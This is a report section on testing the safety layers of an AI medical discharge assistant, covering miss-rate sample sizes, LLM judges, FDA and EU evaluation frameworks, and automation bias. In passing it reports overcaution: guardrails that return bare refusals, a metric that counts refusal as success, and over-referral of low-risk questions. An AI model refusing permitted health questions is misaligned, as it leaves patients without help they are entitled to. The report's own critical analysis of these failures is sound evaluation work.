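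The percentages here are calculated from the study's counts. For Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, the study reports better detection rates than those counts support. Its appendix also gives lower false alarm rates than those here, 6.4% for Llama Guard and 1.3% for ShieldGemma. A device reviewer would ask for an explanation before accepting either set. The harmless questions came from US medical licensing exams, which read nothing like patients' messages.

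The filters also screen for people who want to do harm. None of them would flag a falsely reassuring reply to an innocent question about a swollen calf, so a low miss rate on this benchmark would be no evidence that they catch the discharge assistant's main hazard.

The results should also include what the user sees when the layer blocks a reply. Adding Llama Guard in front of Llama reduced unsafe replies from 1.6% to 0.1%, but it also reduced the score for safe helpfulness from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. The filter returned only a bare refusal, whereas the model on its own had usually refused, explained why and pointed the person towards proper help.

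### How many emergencies a test needs

Suppose the company wants to show that the symptom checker misses fewer than 1% of emergencies. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the checker would catch any one emergency with probability 0.99, and it would catch all of *n* unrelated emergencies with probability 0.99ⁿ. The company needs enough cases to make a perfect score unlikely to be luck, and the usual limit for luck is 5%:

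0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

A test with 299 emergencies and no misses shows a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. A test that allows one miss needs 473 emergencies, and one that allows two needs 628. The company has to choose the number of emergencies beforehand, because if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the result no longer has 95% confidence.

The hardest part is finding 299 emergencies. If they make up 1% of traffic, a random sample would have to contain about 29,900 conversations, and clinicians would have to read all of them to identify the emergencies. In the risk file's example, one conversation in 2,000 is an emergency that the base model would answer unsafely, so a random sample would need about 598,000 conversations to include 299 of those. Even a company that already had a collection of emergencies would need nearly 6,000 of them to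 get 299 unsafe answers, because the model in that example answers 95% safely.

False alarms are much easier to measure, because nearly all messages are harmless. If the checker escalates 50 of 1,000 harmless messages, the true false alarm rate probably lies between 3.8% and 6.5%. The same month of messages can therefore give a company a precise estimate of the false alarm rate and a very uncertain estimate of the miss rate. A sales brochure that reported both to one decimal place would hide this difference.

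### Why scripted emergencies flatter a checker

In practice, companies build an enriched test set, in which emergencies are far more common than in real traffic. Clinicians can write the messages, or staff can collect them from nurses' telephone notes and past incidents. Enrichment inflates one result, the share of alerts that are real. The checker in the report's first example, which had two 5% error rates, gave mostly false alarms because only 2% of messages were emergencies. If half the test messages were emergencies, 95% of its alerts would be real. The company can calculate the share to expect in real traffic if it knows how common emergencies are there.

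It can't correct so easily for messages that are clearer than the ones patients send. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how large that distortion can be. The study used 2,000 messages that 1,679 patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio had sent to their care teams. All the patients were on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians read each message without seeing any AI output and found a hazard in 165 (8.2%). The comparison set was 41 messages written by physicians, 27 of which (65.9%) contained a hazard.

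Claude Opus 4.7 missed 18.5% of hazards in the scripted messages and 70.3% in the real ones, which were shorter and more colloquial. GPT-5.5 missed 14.8% and 67.9%. With retrieval, in which the software gave each model eight similar messages that physicians had already labelled, both models caught every scripted hazard, but their miss rates on the real messages rose to 78.2% and 73.9%. A company that tested only on scripted messages would have concluded that retrieval had solved the problem.

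Basu and colleagues also tried combining tools, as a manufacturer might by adding a second or third layer. They tested 13 tools singly, 217 ways of pooling their votes, and 156 pairs in which both tools had to agree before raising an alarm. No tool or combination met the target they had set in advance for use without a clinician, which was to miss no more than 20% of hazards and flag no more than 20% of harmless messages.

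| Tool or combination | Hazards missed | Harmless messages flagged | Messages for staff, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Hand-written keyword rules | 93.9% | 1.7% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.3% | 12.9% | 143 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.9% | 13.7% | 153 |
| Alarm if any 3 of the 13 tools flag | 31.5% | 42.5% | about 450 |
| Simple word-frequency classifier, set to be cautious | 14.5% | 71.8% | 729 |
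| Alarm if any 2 of the 13 tools flag | 6.1% | 87.2% | 878 |

The last two rows met a different target, set for use with a clinician who reviews every flagged message. They are less impressive than their miss rates suggest. The combination flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages, so nurses would still have to read nearly all of them. It caught 94% of the hazards, while reviewing the same number of messages at random would catch about 88%. Among the messages it cleared, 4.1% still contained a hazard, half the rate in the whole set.

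Combining tools mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Requiring two tools to agree cut false alarms but raised the miss rate. Accepting an alarm from either tool should do the reverse, but it reduces misses only if the tools catch different hazards. Accepting an alarm from either Claude or Gemini caught no more hazards than using Claude alone, because Gemini flagged almost nothing that Claude had not.

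These results don't show that every symptom checker is unsafe. The physicians' hazards included worsening substance use and behavioural health problems as well as emergencies, so the miss rates don't apply directly to blood clots. The language models worked from a single message with one safety prompt, without the patient's record or a chance to ask a question. The researchers chose the word-frequency classifier's cautious setting using results on the test messages themselves, which would inflate its measured performance somewhat. Some of the researchers work for Waymark, a company in San Francisco. The lesson for the discharge assistant is that its test set has to include messages that real patients sent after operations.

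Even a study of this size is too small for the company's purpose. Basu and colleagues chose 2,000 messages to detect a difference of five percentage points between two tools, which requires about 150 hazards. If a checker had caught all 165 hazards, the study would have shown only that its miss rate was below 1.8%, and the company wanted to show 1%.

### Repeated runs, long conversations and groups of patients

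A language model's replies to the same input vary, so each test case needs several runs. Researchers often suppress this variation by setting the model to choose its most probable words and fixing the random seed. This makes a study easier to repeat but does not show how much replies would vary for patients. The company should test with the same settings as the product it will sell.

Repeating the same test cases doesn't replace testing more cases. If the company runs 30 emergencies ten times each and sees no miss, it has 300 results but only 30 kinds of message. Those results support a claim that the checker misses fewer than 9.5% of emergencies, which is much weaker than a claim of 1%. Repeated runs do show whether the checker catches some messages on one run and misses them on another. A useful report therefore gives the number of emergencies missed at least once alongside the average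 miss rate.

A checker has more chances to make both kinds of error in a long conversation. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 40% of harmless ten-message conversations. A patient may reveal an emergency piece by piece, with a sore calf in one message and breathlessness three messages later, so a checker that reads each message alone could miss it. The model's own behaviour can also worsen as a conversation goes on. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) cites a medical benchmark in which safety scores fell from 9.5 to 5.5 during conversations. Basu and colleagues tested only single messages and list conversations as future work. The company therefore has to count results per conversation as well as per message, and to test conversations up to the maximum length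 it allows.

A test set may contain too few hazards to measure the miss rate precisely in each patient group. Of the 1,679 Medicaid patients, 62 were recorded as Hispanic. If hazards were spread evenly, that group would have contributed about six, and a checker that caught all six could still have a true miss rate of 39%. Basu and colleagues attach a warning to any group with fewer than 30 hazards. To show a miss rate below 1% in each of four groups, a company would need to test the checker on 1,196 emergencies, and the checker would have to catch them all. Most companies won't manage that before sale, so they have to decide which groups are most likely to get worse results. For the discharge assistant, these might be patients who write in a second language or have trouble reading, because the checker works on wording.

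### The ten elements in FDA's discussion paper

FDA's discussion paper suggests ten elements that a bench test of a generative device might cover. Digital Health Insights reports that the agency accepts it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input, so the tests would sample the device's abilities. Innolitics lists the elements, and a manufacturer would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk.

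| Element | What the tests would probe |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Time to escalation, false reassurance, escalating too little or too much |
| Staying within scope | Hostile or manipulative input, drift over a conversation, over-refusal |
| Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | False confidence, especially on contested or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, interactions, special populations |
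| Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, range of diagnoses considered, settling on one too early |
| Calculation and measurement | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversion, implausible values |
| Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, encouragement to over-rely on the device |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording, order of information, long conversations |
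| Performance in subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| Competence as an agent | Safe planning, noticing errors in tools, human approval before irreversible steps |

The paper's safety group contains the elements on escalation, scope and uncertainty, which are the closest to what safety layers do. An escalation test of the discharge assistant would use conversations in which warning signs emerge over several messages. The patient might mention a tight calf, accept some advice about raising the leg, and then say that she gets out of breath on the stairs. The tester would record how many messages pass before the assistant tells her to seek emergency care, and whether it keeps reassuring her when she says she'd rather wait. The test would also need conversations that start the same way but turn out harmless, because a device that sends everyone to hospital also fails.

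A scope test also has to check for two kinds of failure, answering too much and refusing too much. The assistant should decline a question about the patient's child, even if the patient pleads or the conversation gradually drifts there. But it should answer a question about showering with a dressing on, even if the question is oddly phrased. The company would therefore have to report how often the assistant answers out-of-scope questions and how often it refuses in-scope ones. The natural way to build such a test is with pairs of similar questions, one just outside the limit and one just inside it.

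The uncertainty tests would examine calibration, which is how closely a device's confidence matches how often it is right. If the assistant describes 100 answers as very likely correct and only 70 of them are, it is overconfident. FDA would treat false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. For example, if surgeons disagree about when patients may drive after a knee operation, an assistant that gives one firm date would fail, even if that date appears in some guideline. An assistant that deferred to the surgeon on every question would pass the uncertainty tests without helping the patient, but it would do poorly on the over-refusal measure.

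Since the paper attaches no pass marks to these elements, a company has to propose its own and defend them from the risk file.

Innolitics also thinks FDA is considering shared benchmarks, which would replace each company's own tests with a common set. According to *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), the main advantage of benchmarks is that they allow direct comparison between models on identical data, so reviewers could compare the discharge assistant with its competitors. But FDA names three weaknesses of public test sets: the model may have seen the questions in training, most models may already score near the top, and the questions may not represent real use. A company would therefore be wise to keep some of its own test messages secret and to retire any that it has used to improve the device.

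### Using a language model to mark the answers

Clinicians can't mark thousands of replies, each run several times, so developers increasingly use another language model to mark them. Innolitics reports that FDA's paper allows for this. The paper's general principles are that the manufacturer sets its methods and pass marks in advance, bases the marking scheme on guidelines or has experts approve it, and uses adjudicators who are independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The expectations about independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM".

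Taken literally, this would seem to prevent the discharge assistant's company from using a judge that it trained itself or that is built on the same supplier's models as the assistant. Innolitics adds that the judge must be qualified for the clinical field and that the company must check it against a sample marked by people. That check is sensible, but it is the consultancy's own advice, and Innolitics sells this kind of test system. It told FDA in 2024 that engineers and radiologists could audit such a judge and require acceptance rates above 95%.

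High agreement with clinicians can be misleading when unsafe replies are rare. If one reply in 100 is unsafe, a judge that passes every reply will agree with the clinicians 99% of the time. A company therefore has to report the judge's miss rate and false alarm rate. Suppose a judge misses 10% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 1% of the assistant's replies are unsafe, the judge will flag 5.85% of all replies, nearly six times the true rate. A company that knows both error rates can correct the total, but it still won't know which replies were unsafe. Measuring the miss rate also requires many unsafe replies marked by clinicians, and such replies are scarce.

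*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* used GPT-5-mini as its judge and checked it against human marking of 200 queries. The judge and the humans agreed 91% of the time on whether a reply was unsafe. That is enough to distinguish a model with 60% unsafe replies from one with 20%, but it only weakly supports the 1.6% unsafe rate reported for Llama, because the judge and the humans disagreed on 9% of cases.

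The judge's independence matters most when it might miss the same errors as the layer. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for answering patients' questions that illustrates this problem. A small model sorts each question by risk, asks the patient for missing details such as pregnancy, and writes safety instructions. GPT-4o-mini drafts a reply under those instructions. Two copies of another small model then score the draft from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and the other for invented or unsupported claims. The system releases the reply only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise, it revises the reply up to three times before blocking it.

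The researchers tested the sorting step alone on 466 difficult patient queries. Turning the layer on reduced unsafe replies from 19.7% to 2.8%. The improvement was uneven, and when patients asked for a prescription, 11.3% of replies were still unsafe, down from 57.7%. This comparison is useful evidence that instructions tailored to the question help.

The study's most striking figures are weaker evidence. Across three benchmarks, the full system released between 98.7% and 99.8% of its replies as safe and reliable, but that classification came from the system's own two checkers. When Nasarian and colleagues tested the checker for invented claims on pairs of true and false answers, it gave the false answer the worse score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That checker is too inaccurate to show that 99.5% of replies are reliable. Under the conditions in FDA's paper, somebody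 else would have to assess the replies.

The study also has no false alarm rate, because it includes no set of ordinary, harmless questions. One of its measures, on which compliance rose from 82.4% to 98.9%, counts a refusal as a success, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. In one example, a parent asks what to give a child with a temperature of 101°F, and the approved reply mainly recommends consulting a professional. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system may refer low-risk questions to clinicians too readily, which would count against it under FDA's elements.

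### When a reply obeys every rule and is still wrong

Fixed rules avoid the problem of unreliable judges, because the same reply always gets the same verdict. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, who work at Duke University, published a preprint in August 2026 on a layer of this kind. Along with each reply, the base model has to fill in a "safety card", a short form stating what type of advice it is giving, how confident it is, what information is missing and whether it recommends escalation. Fifteen fixed rules, arranged in five gates, then check the reply and the card:

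1. The card is complete and in the right format.
2. The advice stays within its permitted type, so patients receive no diagnosis or treatment recommendation.
3. The reply deals properly with missing, contradictory or outdated information.
4. Any record the model looked up belongs to the right patient, and high-impact advice rests on a checked source.
5. The model behaves consistently when testers alter a case, for instance by removing information.

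If a reply breaks a rule, the layer usually sends it back to the model for repair, up to twice, before escalating. It blocks immediately if a record is for the wrong patient.

Wu and colleagues tested five models on 200 synthetic scenarios and another 200 derived from hospital records. They also ran the larger Llama 70B on 2,935 scenarios built from 645 patient encounters at three hospital sites (Emory, Grady and Colorado). The layer had a handoff setting that replaced any reply it could not clear with a fixed message, such as "Please consult your healthcare provider". When handoff was off, the user got the uncleared reply. The table gives results for the configuration the researchers recommend, on the synthetic set for the five models and on the hospital scenarios for Llama 70B.

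| Base model | Rule violations without the layer | Violations with layer and handoff | Replies released with handoff | Violations with layer, no handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 99.5% | 1.0% |
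| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.9% | 0.0% | 96.0% | 4.1% |

With handoff, every model looks safe. Without it, the results range from 0.5% to almost 50%, so a company can't carry over a layer's test results from one base model to another. The column of released replies shows that the weaker models got their low figures because the layer withheld many of their replies, including almost half of Qwen's. Somebody would have to answer those patients, but no clinician did so in the test, where handoff was only the fixed message. The discharge assistant at three in the morning, with no nurse on duty, would be closer to the last column. The researchers regard the test without handoff as an engineering exercise, not a picture of real unsupervised use.

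A violation in this study is a reply that broke one of the layer's own rules. The layer is designed to withhold such replies, so a near-zero rate with handoff is largely a result of the design. Many violations also had little to do with medicine. In the synthetic set, Qwen's replies set off the rules 153 times, and 88 of those were for badly formatted cards. When the researchers gave Llama 8B extra training, its violation rate without the layer rose by 13 to 38 percentage points on three benchmarks. They traced the rise to broken formatting and report that the model's clinical reasoning remained intact. The violation rate is therefore a poor substitute for a clinical miss rate.

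Wu and colleagues had one emergency physician, who did not know the layer's verdicts, review 50 outputs from the Llama 70B test. Of 30 replies that the layer had allowed, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug. The share of potentially harmful replies was 16.7%, while the rule violation rate for the same configuration was 0.0%. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 34%, and a second physician might have judged some replies differently.

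The rules could not have caught these errors, because they compare the reply with a card that the same model filled in. Suppose the discharge assistant tells a patient that a swollen calf is common after knee surgery and suggests raising the leg. The model has missed a possible clot, so it labels the reply as general education, reports high confidence, lists no missing information and recommends no escalation. The reply passes because the card is properly filled in and matches the text, which contains no diagnosis or drug dose. The patient follows the advice and stays at home.

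The researchers found a similar gap on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations written by physicians. With the layer on, Llama 8B had a violation rate of 0.0%. Its scores on the physicians' marking scheme were between 0.02 and 0.07. The researchers attribute these low scores to the model's small size.

The physician's review can't establish the layer's clinical miss rate or false alarm rate. For the 20 withheld replies, the physician saw only the message telling the user to consult a provider, and rated all 20 as lacking critical information. Nobody knows how many of the original drafts were harmful and how many were good answers withheld unnecessarily.

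A rough lower limit on the miss rate can still be estimated. About 25% of Llama 70B's replies broke a rule when no layer was present. If, on a generous assumption, all of those were harmful and the layer stopped or repaired every one, it caught 25 harmful replies in every 100. If 16.7% of the allowed replies were also harmful, about 16 more got through, which makes the miss rate about 40%. At the low end of the uncertainty range, it would be about 22%. The real figure is probably higher, since many of the broken rules concerned paperwork. Measuring the rate would require several physicians to read the original drafts, including the withheld ones, without knowing which the layer had released.

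## Clinical validation of the finished device and its human reviewers

Clinical validation covers what happens after the software produces a reply, which is where a bench test ends. The patient with the swollen calf has to read the reply, believe it and get herself examined. If the symptom checker escalates her message, a nurse has to notice it and ring her in time. The manufacturer has to show that the discharge assistant works for the patients and nurses who will use it.

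### Why regulators judge the finished device

Regulators authorise the product that a manufacturer sells, for the purpose it states, so the evidence has to come from that product. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that FDA's discussion paper rules out evaluating "the foundation model standing alone or other isolated subcomponent". A safety layer inside a larger product is a subcomponent, so excellent results for the symptom checker would not replace results for the whole assistant.

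The law firm WSGR explains that prompts, retrieval, guardrails, workflow and the user interface can all change how a device performs. The Duke tests of fixed rules support this, since the same layer worked far better with some base models than with others.

However, the whole device can do well in a clinical study even if its safety layer is weak. If the base model made few mistakes during the study, the assistant could pass with a checker that did nothing, and the weakness might appear only after the supplier updated the model. Clinical results therefore don't replace the bench tests that compare the device with the layer off and on.

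Covington sees no sign that FDA wants a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. The methods FDA describes correspond to familiar ones, such as performance testing and clinical validation, but they may be hard to apply to open-ended text.

### Consumer chatbots with built-in safeguards

Testing the model alone would miss safeguards that appear only in the finished product, such as ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline and is shown alongside the model's reply. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with 14 written cases of suicidal thoughts, each in 16 versions. The banner appeared for only four of the cases, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten. Six cases described a patient who had identified a method of suicide, and only one of those triggered the banner.

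The tool also erred in the opposite direction, recommending a doctor's visit in 83 of 128 responses to problems that patients could safely monitor at home. It sent none of those patients to an emergency department, so this error mainly leads to unnecessary appointments and worry.

Detecting danger does not guarantee an adequate response to it. *Large language models for late-life depression* compared ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. ChatGPT recognised all the warning signs in 48 of the 60 replies scored for them, but gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of the 30 scored for that. Gemini gave eight complete responses and Doubao four. The gap was much smaller for the respiratory emergencies tested by Xiao and colleagues, where ChatGPT-5.5 recognised all the warning signs in 44 of 50 replies and recommended an acceptable level of urgency in 42. A crisis response has many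 parts, and a model can leave some out. A manufacturer could avoid that by having clinicians write a fixed crisis message for the checker to trigger.

All these tests used invented cases, so they resemble bench tests more than clinical validation. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results in real use, because real users in studies under-report their symptoms and misapply even correct advice.

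### The three parts of clinical evaluation in the EU

EU law requires a clinical evaluation for every medical device. The manufacturer plans the evaluation, gathers clinical data on safety, performance and benefit, and keeps the evaluation up to date after sale. The Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to justify an amount of evidence that suits the device's purpose and risks, rather than setting a fixed amount.

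MDCG 2020-1, a guidance document from the group of national regulators that also wrote the classification guidance, divides the evaluation of software into three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a notified body will usually expect a manufacturer to address each part.

| Part | What the manufacturer shows | Example for the discharge assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | The output corresponds to a real condition, according to accepted medical knowledge | A swollen, warm calf after knee surgery is a recognised sign of a clot |
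| Technical performance | The software produces the intended output accurately and reliably from its inputs | The checker escalates messages that describe such a calf |
| Clinical performance | The output is clinically relevant for the intended patients and users | Patients with possible clots are examined in time, without a flood of needless referrals |

Clinical association is easy to show for the checker, because doctors already use calf swelling and recent surgery to estimate the chance of a clot. It is harder to show for the base model, which can write an unlimited variety of statements about recovery, so the company can't cite a study for each one. Approved leaflets and fixed dose rules help, because each has a source that a reviewer can look up.

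Bench tests provide most of the evidence for technical performance, but clinical performance also depends on people. A checker that escalates 98% of possible clots does little for patients if the nurse doesn't call them until the next afternoon.

The regulation requires a clinical investigation, meaning a study in people, for a new class III device, with narrow exceptions. It does not automatically require one for class IIb software, whose manufacturer may be able to justify using other clinical data. The discharge assistant could plausibly fall into either class, so the company might have to run a clinical study before selling it, depending on how a notified body reads Rule 11.

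### FDA's five forms of clinical confirmation

FDA's discussion paper suggests that manufacturers follow benchmark tests with "clinical confirmation", which, as quoted by Innolitics, "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". The paper describes five forms of confirmation, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The last two columns of the table apply them to safety layers.

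| Form | What happens | What it could show about a layer | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device answers stored messages from real patients | Miss rate on patients' own wording | What patients would have written next or done |
| Shadow deployment | The device processes live messages, but its output stays hidden from patients and staff | Number of alerts per shift, and misses with the layer on and off | Whether a nurse would respond to the alerts |
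| Standardised patients | Trained actors talk to the device | Whether the layer catches symptoms that emerge slowly | How often such conversations occur in practice |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases, sometimes blinded | Whether released and withheld replies were safe | Whether patients understood and acted on the replies |
| Prospective study | Patients use the device in their care, sometimes in a randomised trial | Delays, patients' actions and nurses' responses | Rates of very rare harm, unless the study is huge |

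Lenz considers these methods reasonable and notes their use with other types of device. The difficulty is deciding how many patients or conversations are enough. FDA concedes that the studies may not be large enough for traditional measures of effectiveness and asks for advice on sample sizes.

The invented figures in the discharge assistant's risk file illustrate the problem. Without the checker, 100 patients per million conversations come to harm, and with it, 10. Suppose a randomised trial compared the two versions, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of harm, the number of conversations needed in each group is roughly:

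*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the rate of harm is 0.0001 without the checker (*p*₁) and 0.00001 with it (*p*₂), the trial needs about 106,000 patients in each group (*n*). The expected number of patients harmed in the group without the checker is about 11, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a trial that removed the safeguard to measure that harm.

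Shadow deployment avoids that ethical problem, because the company can process every live message with the checker on and off while nurses answer the patients as usual. About 30,000 messages would supply the 299 emergencies that the bench test required. Patients' later hospital records could confirm which messages came from people with clots, although patients treated elsewhere would be missing.

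The discharge assistant would probably need more than shadow deployment, since patients act on its replies with no clinician in between. Testing could sensibly start with stored messages from patients who had recent operations, then move to a few months of shadow deployment. Actors could then test long conversations, including ones in which the patient plays down her symptoms. Finally, a prospective study could measure how long patients wait for the nurse and how many follow urgent advice. Clinicians would judge the replies at every stage. FDA has cleared UpDoc's narrower, clinician-supervised product without a clinical study.

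Few published studies would help the company's case. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 2.5% of them used a randomised, controlled or prospective design, and only 0.71% of the publications on safety guardrails did. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial was published, and half the trials did not specify the model's version.

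Randomised trials were further behind than other designs mostly because 62% of them had tested a discontinued model family. Among studies of models still under development, the trials were no further behind, so the data give only weak support to the idea that trials lag because they are slow. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest choosing the newest model when registering a trial, or designing the trial so that researchers can replace the model. Replacing the model would be risky in a trial of a safety layer, because the layer may work much less well around the new one.

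### Choosing a comparator

A study also needs a standard for judging the device, and the choice of standard can change the study's conclusion. For open-ended replies, FDA suggests either the consensus of a qualified panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician in practice. A manufacturer could also compare the device with the same device without the safety layer.

Suppose a panel agrees that 300 messages need emergency care. The discharge assistant escalates 280 of them, the median nurse escalates 270, and the assistant without its checker escalates 260. The company could truthfully report that its product missed 20 emergencies, that it caught 10 more than the median nurse, or that the checker raised the number caught by 20. The first figure is the number of patients left at risk, but only the third measures the safety layer.

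A panel can set an unrealistically high standard, because its members have time to read and confer that a nurse on a busy shift lacks. The median clinician is a fairer comparison for judging overall benefit, but the software and the median clinician can miss the same number of problems and still pose different risks. Nurses vary in what they miss, and a colleague may catch one nurse's mistake, while the software could make the same mistake at every hospital that uses it. The discharge assistant's company should therefore report the assistant's miss rate against the panel, even if it also compares the assistant with nurses.

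FDA also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be the care a patient would get without the device, which might be delayed or absent. WSGR adds that the clinician and the AI may need to be assessed together. Researchers can't predict their joint performance from how each performs alone. In one randomised trial summarised by *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly alone. In a 2026 trial, physicians working with AI made better diagnoses than those using conventional resources, but were not clearly better than the AI alone. A company that plans to rely on a nurse's review has to test the nurse and the software together.

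### The proposal to license AI like a clinician

FDA's discussion paper borrows from the training of physicians, but some health policy researchers want to go further and give AI systems a licence. *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, by Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) with Ateev Mehrotra, argues that the device framework was designed for narrow tools. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises its argument that one company may build the underlying model, another may adapt it and a third may add extensions, with no clear accountability under the rules.

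Under their proposal, an AI system would pass "national board examinations" and then complete a supervised pilot in accredited health systems. Its licence would specify what it could do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. The system would take updated tests every year, and a board could suspend the licence or require more guardrails.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a licensing proposal for autonomous systems in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes an AI providing primary care in a rural clinic that has lost its physicians. The AI would have to match or beat the median human score on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its licence would expire after a year or two. Bergman argues that autonomous systems could overcome a shortage of clinicians,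 while AI that only assists clinicians can't.

The supervised pilot is the most useful part of the proposal for judging safety layers. It would show whether handoff works in a particular clinic, with its own staff and opening hours, which a central document review can't establish. Annual retesting would also suit products whose base model changes.

Both proposals share a weakness, which is that they depend on federal capabilities that don't yet exist. Penn LDI reports that Bergman's team wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight to provide them. The examinations are also a weakness. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that models can do well on licensing examinations without being safe at triage, and an examination designed for people assumes abilities that a model may lack. Suspending a widely used AI system could also disrupt more care than suspending one doctor, because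 many clinics might lose a service on the same day.

What the licence covers also matters. According to *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, published by CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, the first proposal would license the base model. A hospital could then use a licensed model with a good symptom checker, a poor one or none at all. Bergman's version avoids much of this problem by limiting the licence to a defined scope in a particular setting. That is close to FDA's focus on the finished device, and FDA could adopt many of the same tests without creating a licence.

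### How often human reviewers miss unsafe advice

Manufacturers often respond to doubts about a language model by adding a clinician who can overrule it. In the risk file, that clinician is a risk control and, like any other control, has a miss rate. Automation bias can make that rate high.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool in routine use at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians could send a patient's de-identified record to GPT-4o and receive advice on diagnosis and treatment. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, non-physicians who may diagnose and prescribe independently. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024.

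The panel found harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), 37 of them raising major safety concerns. Of the 115 recommendations, 25 appeared in full in the final notes and 42 in part, and the clinicians did not act on the other 48. As a safety layer, the clinicians wholly or partly let through 58% of the harmful advice, with a plausible range of about 49% to 67%. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

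That figure doesn't apply directly to a nurse whose job is to approve replies. The Kenyan clinicians were using the tool for advice, and some may have planned the same treatment before they saw its recommendation. The tool also led to safer notes in 118 encounters. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a clinician will stop nearly every unsafe reply. If a nurse reviewed the discharge assistant's replies and let through the same share of unsafe ones, the 50 unsafe replies per million conversations that get past the checker would fall only to 29.

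The review also shows that a high score for following guidelines does not rule out harm. The panel judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses fully or mostly followed local guidelines. Even if the other 14 were all harmful, at least 101 of the 1,455 were harmful too.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that isolated the effect of incorrect AI advice on 44 physicians. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

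Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show how either would have performed without it. It does show that a 20-hour course is not enough to justify claiming a low miss rate in a risk file.

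Experience may help more than a course does, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists read 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The nurse who uses the discharge assistant could come to trust a usually correct checker in the same way.

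Citations can also weaken human review. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones.

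Physicians who had been right were more likely to switch to the system's wrong answer when they thought a citation supported it. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no citation supported the system. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged the support, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The discharge assistant's company should still test retrieval and nurse review together, because quoting the hospital's leaflet could make the nurse less likely to reject a wrong reply.

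Evidence from real care is somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for a specialist. The researchers found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help, which is evidence that physicians didn't copy its output wholesale. But notes could also look alike if physicians paid little attention to the chatbot, and the result doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

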